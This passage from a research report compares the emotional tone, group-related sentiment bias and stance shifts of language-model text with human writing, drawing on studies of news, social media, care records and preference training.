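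When the prompt is a question, people and models both see the whole task, but the wording still matters. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model answered the same questions worded with different emotions. Its answers to negatively worded questions tended to "rebound" to a neutral or positive tone, and on sensitive topics such as politics the wording made almost no difference. Angry questions could therefore produce a wider gap between people and models than polite ones.

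### News

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues used a trained classifier to give every opening paragraph one emotion label:

| Emotion | Journalists | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.2% | 53.7–56.6% |
| Fear | 10.8% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Disgust | 9.4% | 7.2–8.3% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 8.8–9.7% |
| Joy | 8.3% | 8.5–9.8% |
| Anger | 8.0% | 6.1–7.7% |
| Surprise | 2.9% | 2.7–3.5% |

The differences are small. Fear, disgust, sadness and anger together account for 36.7% of the journalists' paragraphs and 32–34% of the models'. All six models were early base models (four from the first Llama family, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B), so preference training can't explain the gap. Not having the story might explain it, since a headline often names a frightening event without the details that make the paragraph below it frightening.

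The differences in the Portuguese study are much larger. Rodrigues and colleagues had GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B write counterparts to about 100 factual and 100 false articles, and counted words with LIWC. The table shows how much more or less often the three models used each kind of word than the human writers did:

| Kind of word | Factual news | False news |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | +114% to +133% | +70% to +79% |
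| Negative emotion | +20% to +44% | +5% to +22% |
| Anger | −15% to −23% | −33% to −51% |
| Sadness | −23% to −39% | −18% to +37% |
| Anxiety | +5% to +57% | −39% to −46% |

Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the models consistently reduced negative emotions. The second row doesn't support this, because negative words overall became more common in all six comparisons, although none of the increases was statistically significant. Only anger fell reliably, along with anxiety in the false stories. The rise in both positive and negative emotional words resembles what Abdulhai and colleagues found when models revised student essays.

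A doubling can also be a small change in absolute terms. If positive words rise from 2% of a text to 4%, the text contains two more of them per hundred words. Some of these words may express little feeling. For example, "importance" was among the words most typical of all three models' false stories. If LIWC counts such words as positive, part of the increase comes from the models' tendency to stress why things matter.

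False news is the clearest example of how a prompt can create a difference in emotional tone. Rodrigues and colleagues note that people who write false news often use anger to provoke readers. A one-sentence summary used as a prompt leaves out most of that anger. Measuring how much of the difference comes from the models would require giving human writers the same summaries.

### Replies on social media

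Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*, compared models' replies with people's replies to the same messages. They asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, to answer messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier to tell from the reply alone whether a person or a model had written it, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

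When the prompt described the user's interests and style, the classifier was right at least 87% of the time for every model and platform. To make the replies more lifelike, the researchers added ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt, then related posts, and finally trained the models on users' messages. The best combination for each model typically lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 10 points. Having each model write 20 replies and picking the one most likely to pass as human usually lowered it by another 5 to 10. The paper's main result, 70–80% accuracy, therefore reflects extensive efforts to make the replies more lifelike.

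Emotional tone was the difference between model and human replies that better prompts reduced least. Models trained to follow instructions wrote fewer toxic replies than people did. Better prompts corrected most of the models' overuse of hashtags and mentions, but toxicity remained a useful clue for identifying model-written replies on all three platforms and became more important on X and Reddit. Sentiment also became a more prominent clue.

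Pagan and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they call emotional language the clearest marker of artificial text. After the improvements, average word length was the strongest single clue on two of the three platforms. On X, only two models still differed significantly from people in any of the topics and emotions the researchers counted with a word list. The Reddit messages all came from a politics forum, where people are probably ruder than elsewhere, so the toxicity gap may be smaller in friendlier places.

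Text from the Llama and Apertus base models was the hardest to tell from human writing, for training-related reasons discussed later in this report. But text that is hard to detect can still differ from human writing in emotional tone. The smaller Llama base model was among the hardest to detect, yet its writing on Reddit differed from people's in all ten of the word categories that most often separated models from humans, while the Apertus model's differed in only one.

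Most of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and none was a leading model of 2026. The one large model, Llama 3.1 70B, did no better than the smaller Llama models.

### Answers to questions

Ha and O’Donoghue, in *Comparing Human and Machine Generated Text for Sentiment*, used VADER to score human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, from a collection published in 2023:

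| Topic | Words: human | Words: ChatGPT | Sentiment: human | Sentiment: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 176 | 233 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Open questions | 31 | 356 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Computer science | 193 | 183 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Medicine | 82 | 196 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

ChatGPT's answers were more positive than the human ones on three of the four topics. For open questions, the gap could be due to length, since ChatGPT wrote more than eleven times as much and VADER gives longer texts more extreme scores. Length can't explain the gap for computer science, where ChatGPT's answers scored higher despite being slightly shorter.

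The medical answers showed the opposite difference, but it was not statistically significant. A longer medical answer can name more diseases and side effects, and VADER scores many of those words as negative however kindly the answer is written. TextBlob, another scoring program, gave the human and ChatGPT answers average scores within 0.04 of each other on every topic. The paper prints the same test statistic for finance, open questions and computer science, probably because of a copying error, so it is uncertain whether those three differences are significant.

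Models' answers to people in distress are warmer than the scores for medicine might suggest. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts by people looking for support. Raters gave three models' replies average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, and gave replies by people with a background in psychology an average of 3.71.

### Academic prose

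Human academic writing is so neutral that a model can hardly make it more so. Mansfield and colleagues scored the continuations with a classifier that recognises 27 emotions as well as neutral language. A sentence can count towards several columns of this table:

| Writer | Neutral | Approval | Admiration | Optimism | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.6% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
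| GPT-5 mini | 84.1% | 16.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 20.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.2% | 21.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |

GPT-4o expressed almost four times as much approval as the human authors, and it approved of broader things. A human author wrote that inventors' mobility "may" help distant teams to collaborate, while GPT-4o praised a combination of approaches for "empowering us to address the pressing environmental and engineering challenges of our time". GPT-4o's sentence sounds like the end of an essay, so part of the gap in approval may come from models starting their conclusions early.

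The classifier was trained on Reddit comments, where approval probably looks different from approval in a journal, so its percentages could be wrong for both human and model writing. But that would not explain why GPT-5 mini came so much closer to the human authors than GPT-4o did, and a result for one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next.

### The emotional course of stories

An average score doesn't reflect the order of events, which matters a great deal in a story. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 little-known recent films and had GPT-4 write a synopsis for each film from its genre, its opening situation and a changed title. Trained readers then classified 440 of the synopses by how the main character's fortunes rise and fall.

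The character's fortunes decline steadily in 14.6% of the human plots and 1.3% of GPT-4's. They fall, recover and fall again in 9.3% of the human plots and 1.7% of GPT-4's, and improve steadily in 4.4% of the human plots and 13.0% of GPT-4's. In the most common pattern for both, a character starts well, gets into trouble and finds a way out. More than half of GPT-4's plots follow it.

GPT-4's stories also reached the major setback and the climax earlier than the human synopses did, and they were less tense. Their characters' emotions were more positive than those in the human plots, and the gap widened from the midpoint to the end. GPT-4 supplied the adjectives for those emotions, so this measurement, unlike the readers' classification of the plots, depends on GPT-4's reading of its own stories.

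More recent work has similar findings. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension by how well a model can predict a story's ending, and reports that stories by leading models had less tension than any other collection tested. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a study by Rettberg and Wigers in which AI-written stories softened conflict and favoured nostalgia and reconciliation.

Fiction can also become more neutral. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) gives the example of a story in which a painter wakes after an uncanny episode. For this one story, the human continuation was 32% neutral and a base model's was 50%. A model with further training on checkable tasks had the painter wake feeling "strangely refreshed", and its continuation was 68% neutral.

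Some of this neutrality may come from how models describe feelings. *StoryScope* (2026) found that human authors named emotions outright 29% of the time, compared with 8% for AI. Instead of writing that a character "felt afraid", a model might describe a tight chest and cold sweat. A program that counts emotion words would miss that fear, so word counts probably understate the emotion in AI-written fiction.

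In *Making Sense of “Cozy Chaos”*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu avoided the problem of missing information by giving 24 students and 24 models the same test of inventing words and completing figures of speech. Models produced 12 of the 15 most positive sets of answers, and students produced 12 of the 15 most negative. For the phrase "a sea of...", students offered broken hearts and unsolicited advice from an aunt, while a model offered "endless serenity". The sample is small and the students were not native speakers of English, but the prompt can't explain the difference.

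### Suggested phrases

Many people encounter machine-written text as a few suggested words in grey on a keyboard, which they can accept or ignore. The best-known experiment on the tone of such suggestions predates today's chatbots. *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) describes a phone keyboard that offered whole phrases to people reviewing restaurants. The keyboard used a simple statistical model of word sequences.

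They first checked the keyboard's ordinary suggestions. Although they had trained it on equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars, raters judged its phrases more positive than what reviewers had written in 164 of 263 cases at the start of a sentence. Single-word suggestions showed no clear slant.

Then 38 people each wrote four reviews, two with positively slanted suggestions and two with negatively slanted ones. The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants wouldn't read them as advice. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones. This difference was about three-quarters as large as the difference between reviews one star apart. The amount of negative content did not change significantly.

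The "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average, which may be why they didn't make anyone harsher. Nobody wrote without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary keyboard's suggestions make reviews more positive. They probably do, because the ordinary suggestions were about as positive as the deliberately positive ones.

### Suggested replies

Messaging programs also suggest complete replies, such as a cheerful "Sounds good!". In one of two experiments in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 291 pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue by text. Both people in a pair got Google's suggested replies, a positive set, a negative set or no suggestions. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive suggestions or Google's. Google's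 replies had about the same effect as the positive set, but conversations with Google's replies were not significantly more positive than those with no suggestions.

The change came almost entirely from the suggested messages that people sent. When the researchers left those out, the four groups hardly differed. This limits how far the average tone can move. If one message in seven is a suggestion, and each suggestion is 0.3 points more positive than what the person would have typed, the average rises by about 0.04.

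The other experiment, with 219 pairs, gave some evidence that the tone also spreads. When one person used more suggested replies, the partner's messages became more positive, even those the partner typed. This result was barely statistically significant, and the larger experiment did not find a similar effect. Using suggested replies also made people seem more cooperative to their partners, but people whose partners suspected them of using suggestions seemed less cooperative. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports that an earlier study by Hohenstein and Jung found that suggested replies increased trust between partners, possibly because of their positive wording.

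A suggested phrase may influence the writer's own words more than a suggested reply does, because the writer still has to finish the sentence. One of Arnold's participants said, "At times I felt like the predictions were guiding my writing." *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on records of 1,291 writing sessions, describes how this happens with current models. People who saw suggestions at the cursor stopped searching their memories for ideas and began to judge and develop the model's suggestions. The paper also cites experiments in which slanted suggestions changed the opinions people expressed and their attitudes afterwards.

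In some tools, the designers choose the tone. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants writing messages of gratitude could press a button for advice. The designers had instructed the model to suggest ways to make the draft "more heartfelt and detailed". Participants who pressed the button had asked for help, but they may not have wanted a more emotional message.

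### Differences that recur and differences that reverse

Reduced hostility is the most widespread finding. Models wrote fewer angry paragraphs from headlines and used fewer angry words in both kinds of Portuguese news, and models trained to follow instructions replied less toxically on social media. Even in academic prose, where people express little disapproval, the four models in the table expressed slightly less. Sadness doesn't follow the same pattern. The base models' news paragraphs were sad slightly more often than the journalists', and in false Portuguese news Llama used more sad words than people while the other two models used fewer. The evidence that models avoid hostility is therefore stronger than the evidence that they avoid negative emotion in general.

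Positive language is also more common in most genres, though medical answers may be an exception. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that studies consistently found AI text more neutral than human text but disagreed about whether it was more positive or more negative. The academic continuations contradict the finding on neutrality. In a way, so does a study the survey cites, in which Markowitz and colleagues found AI-written hotel reviews more emotional than human ones.

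The human starting point could explain much of this. If models tend towards a habitual level of emotion, as the rewriting experiments suggested, they should seem flat beside a political argument and gushing beside a journal article. The continuations that Mansfield and colleagues collected partly test this, because the same classifier scored six kinds of writing, from blogs to film scripts. GPT-4o expressed more approval than people did, and the gap was much larger in academic prose than elsewhere. But GPT-4o was also less neutral than people across all six kinds combined, so its habitual level, if it has one, is well above that of most human prose.

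## Tone that depends on who or what the text is about

A language model could soften complaints from women more than identical complaints from men, or write more warmly about one political party than another. This is a different problem from softening every complaint by the same amount, which treats all customers alike. An average over all texts can hide differences between groups, since opposite shifts may cancel out.

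### Changing one detail

The usual test compares the tone of many outputs from a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ in only one detail, such as a name, gender, occupation or party. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) set out this method for generated text in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They gave GPT-2, an early base model, an opening that introduced "my friend" as either a baker or an accountant, and had it continue each version 1,000 times. A sentiment program scored the continuations from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and those about bakers came out more positive.

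To express the difference as a number, Huang and colleagues used the Wasserstein-1 distance. Pick a cutoff τ, find the share of each set of texts that scores above it, and take the gap between the two shares. The distance is the average gap over all cutoffs from 0 to 1:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left| P(S_A > \tau) - P(S_B > \tau) \right| d\tau$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores of texts generated from the two inputs. If both sets have the same number of scores, there is a shortcut: sort each set, pair the scores in order, and average the gaps. For the scores {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} and {0.4, 0.6, 0.8}, the gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the distance is 0.1. The cutoffs give the same answer. Between 0.2 and 0.4, and again between 0.5 and 0.6, the shares differ by a third, and elsewhere they are equal, which makes (0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.1. For the baker and the accountant, the distance was 0.13.

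In the worked example, the averages (0.5 and 0.6) differ by 0.1, the same as the distance, so the distance adds no information. But {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} and {0.5, 0.5, 0.5} both average 0.5, and the distance between them is 0.2. A model with these scores would write neutrally about one person every time, but would write one harsh, one neutral and one glowing text about the other, and the equal averages would not help someone who received only the harsh text.

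The distance doesn't show which group got the warmer texts, so researchers also need the averages. It is also never quite zero in practice. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two sets of 1,000 from the same source will typically be about 0.01 apart, and two sets of 50 about 0.06. In one check, Huang and colleagues had people rate 50 continuations about a designer and 50 about an accountant. The distance was 0.333 for an ordinary model and 0.056, about what chance would produce, for a model with extra training to reduce the difference.

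Zero difference in tone is not always the right target either. A model could reach it by ignoring the changed word, and the extra training pushed models in that direction. In one comparison, the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9% to between 1.8% and 6.4%, depending on the training method and its strength. Some differences are also appropriate, since a model shouldn't write the same things about Libya and Iceland, two of the test words. The test shows that the changed detail affected the tone, but people have to decide whether it should have.

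### When the scoring program takes sides

A difference in tone between texts about two groups might reflect real differences in the source texts. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because their source texts are identical except for the detail that identifies the group. However, a judge's rating may still depend on who the text is about, as described earlier.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news and had seven language models judge the sentiment towards the person named. The labels should not depend on the name, but they did for every model in all six languages tested. On average, the models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those of the right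 and far right. The slant was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in larger models.

GPT-4o-mini, which Alessa and colleagues used to judge summaries, was one of the seven. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones, the labels became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate, but some inconsistency remained.

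Conventional classifiers can have the same fault, and it may come from the people who labelled their training texts. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) audits a Polish sentiment model to trace the source. The researchers tested whether politicians' parties predicted the model's scores, retrained the model without texts that mentioned those politicians, and surveyed the labellers about their own politics.

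Huang and colleagues guarded against the problem by scoring everything with three tools. One counted positive and negative opinion words. It was the least accurate (70% on a standard test, against 93% for a trained classifier), but its list contained no names, countries or occupations, so the changed word could not affect the score directly. A simpler check is to score the paired inputs before any model rewrites them, since any difference between those scores must come from the tool.

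### "We are" and "They are"

Changing a single pronoun is enough to change the tone. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models, each of which wrote 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are". A trained classifier sorted the sentences into positive, neutral and negative. The study also scored human-written sentences with the same openings from web text of the kind used to train models, and sentences from real conversations with chatbots.

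| Source of the sentences | "We" sentences: higher odds of being positive | "They" sentences: higher odds of being negative |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models given only the two words | 93% | 115% |
| Human web text | 68% | 70% |
| Three model families before training on partisan posts | 86% | 83% |
| The same families afterwards | 361% | 550% |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users in the same conversations | 86% | 158% |

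These figures compare odds, although Hu and colleagues describe them as how much "more likely" a sentence was to be positive or negative. A change in odds sounds larger than the corresponding change in shares. If 30% of "They" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that 45% of "We" sentences were positive.

Ten other ways of classifying sentiment gave broadly the same results, so a quirk of one classifier is unlikely to explain them. It is less clear whether the models distort anything. For most of the 56 models, the gap between "We" and "They" was statistically indistinguishable from the human average, so these models mostly reproduce a pattern already present in English text. People who write "We are" on the web are often presenting a company or a club, and naturally say something nice about it.

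Further training on partisan posts made language models much more biased in favor of "us" over "them". Hu and colleagues trained models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. One Republican model then wrote that "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and a Democratic one called its opponents "just as despicable as Trump supporters". Both "We" and "They" sentences became less positive overall, but the drop was larger for "They" sentences. When the researchers first removed all the positive sentences about "us" and all the negative ones about "them" from the tweets, the smallest GPT-2 model ended up with about as much bias as before the training, or less. Removing only half of these sentences made little difference.

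Models trained to follow instructions generally showed smaller gaps, but part of the improvement may come from the prompt. Hu and colleagues had to prompt most of these models differently, using a random sentence from the web as context. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, this second prompt reduced both gaps for one model and increased both for another.

### Men's and women's care records

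The most practical test so far used social workers' notes about older people. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took 617 descriptions of people's care needs from a London local authority and made a second version of each in which only the gender differed. For example, "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", with "he" and "his" throughout. Two models from 2019 (BART and T5) and two from 2024 (Llama 3 and Gemma) then summarised both versions at six lengths.

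Rickman first ran three sentiment tools on the unsummarised pairs of texts, which were identical except for gender, and dropped one tool because it scored the two versions significantly differently. The other two tools produced these differences for the summaries, on scales from 0 to 1. A plus sign means women's summaries were more positive.

| Model | SiEBERT | Regard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.042 | +0.007 |
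| BART | +0.009 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| T5 | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| Llama 3 | −0.006 (not significant) | −0.002 (not significant) |

Both tools rated Gemma's summaries more positive for women and T5's more positive for men. The largest difference was 0.042, for Gemma on SiEBERT. SiEBERT classes each sentence as positive or negative, so this means about four more positive sentences per hundred for women. The effect is small, and it is doubtful that the tools measure the tone of care notes well. Their scores hardly correlated (0.09), and as summaries got longer, one tool rated them more positive and the other more negative.

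The wording is more informative. Gemma's summaries of women's records contained 4% fewer terms for physical health and 8% fewer for mental health than its summaries of men's records. "Unable" appeared 276 times for women and 373 times for men, and "complex" appeared 105 times for women and 167 times for men. Of 19 uses of "disabled", 18 referred to men. In one pair of summaries, the man had been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma was also much more likely to open a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") than by stating her needs directly. In a short summary, that opening uses space that could have gone to a diagnosis.

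So the more positive summaries were probably less helpful. A care manager who reads that a man has a complex medical history, and that a woman with the same history lives in a town house, may well decide that the man needs help sooner. Rickman did not test this on care managers. But the omissions are well established. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases, across all the summaries, in which a model had invented a diagnosis, so Gemma was leaving out women's conditions rather than adding conditions to the men's summaries.

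BART and T5 more often included different facts for women and men. From one record, BART wrote an extra sentence about the woman, saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. These counts are too small for statistical significance, but one such sentence could matter a great deal to the person it describes.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, themes or individual words. This also supports the method, because flaws in the paired texts or the word counts would probably have produced differences in Llama 3's summaries too. Rickman found the same contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 with about 400 synthetic case notes. Llama 3's result may not extend to other material, because Rickman cites work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when it summarised Wikipedia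 content. The design also can't cover records where gender properly matters, such as those that mention domestic violence or a mastectomy. Rickman removed these because swapping the gender would have changed the situation.

### Which side a text takes

Stance, the side a text takes, is separate from its sentiment. "I am furious that the council wants to close our library" and "I would love to see our library stay open" take the same side but have opposite sentiments. A model can change either one without changing the other.

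AI writing assistance can change readers' impressions of a writer in ways that seem to conflict. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, bullet points or just a rating of agreement, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. On scales from 0 to 100, the assisted paragraphs made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, but also 4.5 points friendlier, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry.

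A researcher who measured only the sentiment of such paragraphs might conclude that the models had moderated the debate. People rated the paragraphs, so a biased classifier can't explain the result, though readers have biases too. The study compared paragraphs by the same writer on the same proposal, so differences between people who use AI and those who don't can't explain it either. Changes were smaller when the model had a full paragraph than when it had only a rating or bullet points. In a follow-up experiment, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not make the increase in extremity significantly smaller.

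These results seem to contradict those of Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that heavy chatbot users wrote more essays that took no side. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model an opinion to express, while the essay writers could give the chatbot the question before forming an opinion themselves.

### Posts that change sides

Models can also push texts towards one side of an issue. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 13 contested topics. The models improved existing tweets about some topics and drafted posts from one-sentence arguments about others, with instructions to keep "the user's voice and meaning". For each topic, five classifiers compared each text with human texts for and against, and together scored it from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

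Some posts switched sides altogether. The table gives the percentage that did so with Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, and with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model tested:

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improved posts* | | | | |
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
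| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| *Drafted posts* | | | | |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Nuclear energy | 27.3 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 1.6 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| School uniforms | 7.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

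The direction of the change was mostly the same for all nine models, but the size of the change varied widely. For posts against feminism, the share that switched ranged from 17% to 61%. Larger models did better in the Llama and Gemma families but worse in the Qwen family.

Some of these switches are scoring errors. The classifiers labeled 82% of human posts on feminism correctly, and the researchers used only originals that had been labeled correctly, so new mistakes on the rewrites would look like switches. But such mistakes should occur in both directions, and they are unlikely to produce a split of 61% to 0.4%. The switches on school uniforms and Trump are weak evidence of slant because the rates are similar in both directions.

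Some outputs reverse the original post's stance. Someone mocked a climate warning with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral, a small model from Mistral, took the sarcasm literally and returned an earnest post about thinning Arctic ice, tagged "#ClimateAction". A Llama model turned a post tagged "#AbortionIsMurder" into praise for a strong woman, tagged "#ProChoice".

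Tsirtsis and colleagues based their main analysis on rewrites that took the same side as the original post, because few people would publish a post that contradicted their views. Even these rewrites shifted in stance. Among improved posts, Gemma's versions shifted in favour of every topic except atheism.

A general push towards pleasant wording might explain why that list includes both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which a simple political leaning would not. Supporters of a candidate or cause tend to write warmly about it and opponents with scorn, so a classifier trained on their posts could mistake a friendlier tone for more support. One writer planned to vote for Clinton but wanted her campaign to stop sending emails. A model's more cheerful version raised the classifier's score from 0.72 to 0.98, although the writer's position had hardly changed. The same explanation fits atheism,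 because many posts against it are hopeful messages about faith, while those in favour often ridicule religion.

Pleasantness can't fully explain the scores, which also change with politics. When the researchers told Gemma to support liberal or conservative views, the slant shifted as expected, and more liberal instructions favoured Clinton and hurt Trump. To separate politics from warmth, people would have to judge each post's political side and tone without knowing who wrote it, as Röttger's readers did with the paragraphs.

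### Stated views and the views in edited text

Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict how it will slant someone else's text. Tsirtsis and colleagues had the models write a statement about each topic and compared the opinion in it with the slant in the improved posts. The correlation was 0.41, so stated views account for about 17% of the variation in slant. On atheism, models expressed a favourable view when asked directly but tended to move other people's posts against it.

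A model's stated views seem to matter more when models argue with each other. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) assigned opposing or similar opinions to two copies of a model and had them debate. In many cases the copies soon drifted towards the opinion the model gave when asked alone. The drift was weaker for GPT-4o and Grok than for four smaller models. Unlike a request to polish a post, a debate invites a model to change its position.

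A company's instructions to its model can also favour one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature on X that has the chatbot Grok add background to posts. They ran Grok with the company's published instructions on 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. More than half of Grok's statements about the anti-abortion posts supported the writer's side, and 4% opposed it. For the posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of the statements supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it.

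The two sets of posts differed in content as well as stance, so this gap alone doesn't prove a bias. Perhaps the anti-abortion posts led to more supporting facts because of their content. The researchers then kept the posts the same and removed one line of the instructions at a time. When they removed the line "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant.

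## How training gives models their habitual tone

A company's instructions can change a model's slant, as with Grok on X, but models have a habitual tone even without such instructions. This tone could come from the text a base model learns to predict, the example responses it imitates during supervised fine-tuning, or raters' preferences. There is strong evidence that training can set a model's tone, but it is much less clear which stage produces which habit, because few experiments have followed one model's tone from stage to stage.

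### The training text

In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that people everywhere favour positive words. Their evidence came from small studies, and later work on word lists gave conflicting results. Dodds, Clark and colleagues tested the idea in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), using 24 collections of text in ten languages, from books and news to tweets and song lyrics. They paid native speakers to rate how the most common words made them feel, from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), with 50 ratings per word. In every collection, the median word scored above the neutral 5.

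A base model learns to predict such text, so it should also lean positive. That could explain why models sound positive, but not why they sound more positive than people do. The early base models that continued New York Times headlines expressed joy only slightly more often than the journalists did.

A model's lean toward positive words can grow if the program favours the likeliest continuation. Suppose a model gives a cheerful next word a probability of 60% and a gloomy one 40%. At the lowest temperature, the program picks the cheerful word every time. Using common words would not have this effect on its own, because Dodds and colleagues found common and rare words about equally positive, with average positivity scores falling by only about 0.1 points for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking.

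### How preference training magnifies a small preference

Preference training rewards a model for outputs that raters would like and penalises it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the ideal result of this trade-off:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability of text $y$ after prompt $x$ before the training, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability afterwards, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its earlier behaviour and the less the reward changes it.

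Suppose a model is equally likely to write two drafts of a reply, and the more pleasant one earns 0.5 more reward. With β = 0.25, the more pleasant draft becomes $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. The model then writes it 7.4/8.4 = 88% of the time.

Reward models usually learn their scale from how often raters prefer one text to another. On that scale, a gap of 0.5 means that raters chose the pleasanter draft in about 62% of comparisons. The trained model therefore exaggerates the raters' taste whenever β is below 1. Even a slight preference can become noticeable:

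| β | Model's share of pleasanter drafts if 62% of raters prefer them | Share if 52% of raters prefer them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 69% |

Real training may not reach these figures. Ziegler and colleagues found a clear gap between their models and the ideal after two million practice texts, although more training closed most of it.

### A model trained to be cheerful

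Ziegler and colleagues used this method to give GPT-2 a positive tone. The model continued excerpts from fiction, and people picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's for 88% of the excerpts. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter at a police station. The policeman smiles in all three sample continuations from the trained model and in none of the three from the original.

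The raters were not very consistent. Two raters picked the same continuation 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but their judgements were still enough to produce a steady tone.

In another run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured whatever people would have liked least. The model still wrote fluently because the training continued to keep its output close to natural language. The instructions had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

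These results show that preference training can move tone in either direction. But the raters were told to choose happy text. Chatbot raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, so a positivity shift would require them to favour pleasant wording without being asked to.

### Whether reward models favour pleasant wording

The direct evidence for such a preference is modest. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared the responses people chose with those they rejected. The chosen responses expressed joy and love slightly more often and anger slightly less often, but sentiment alone barely predicted the choice. By the arithmetic above, a preference this weak could still shift a model's tone if β were small.

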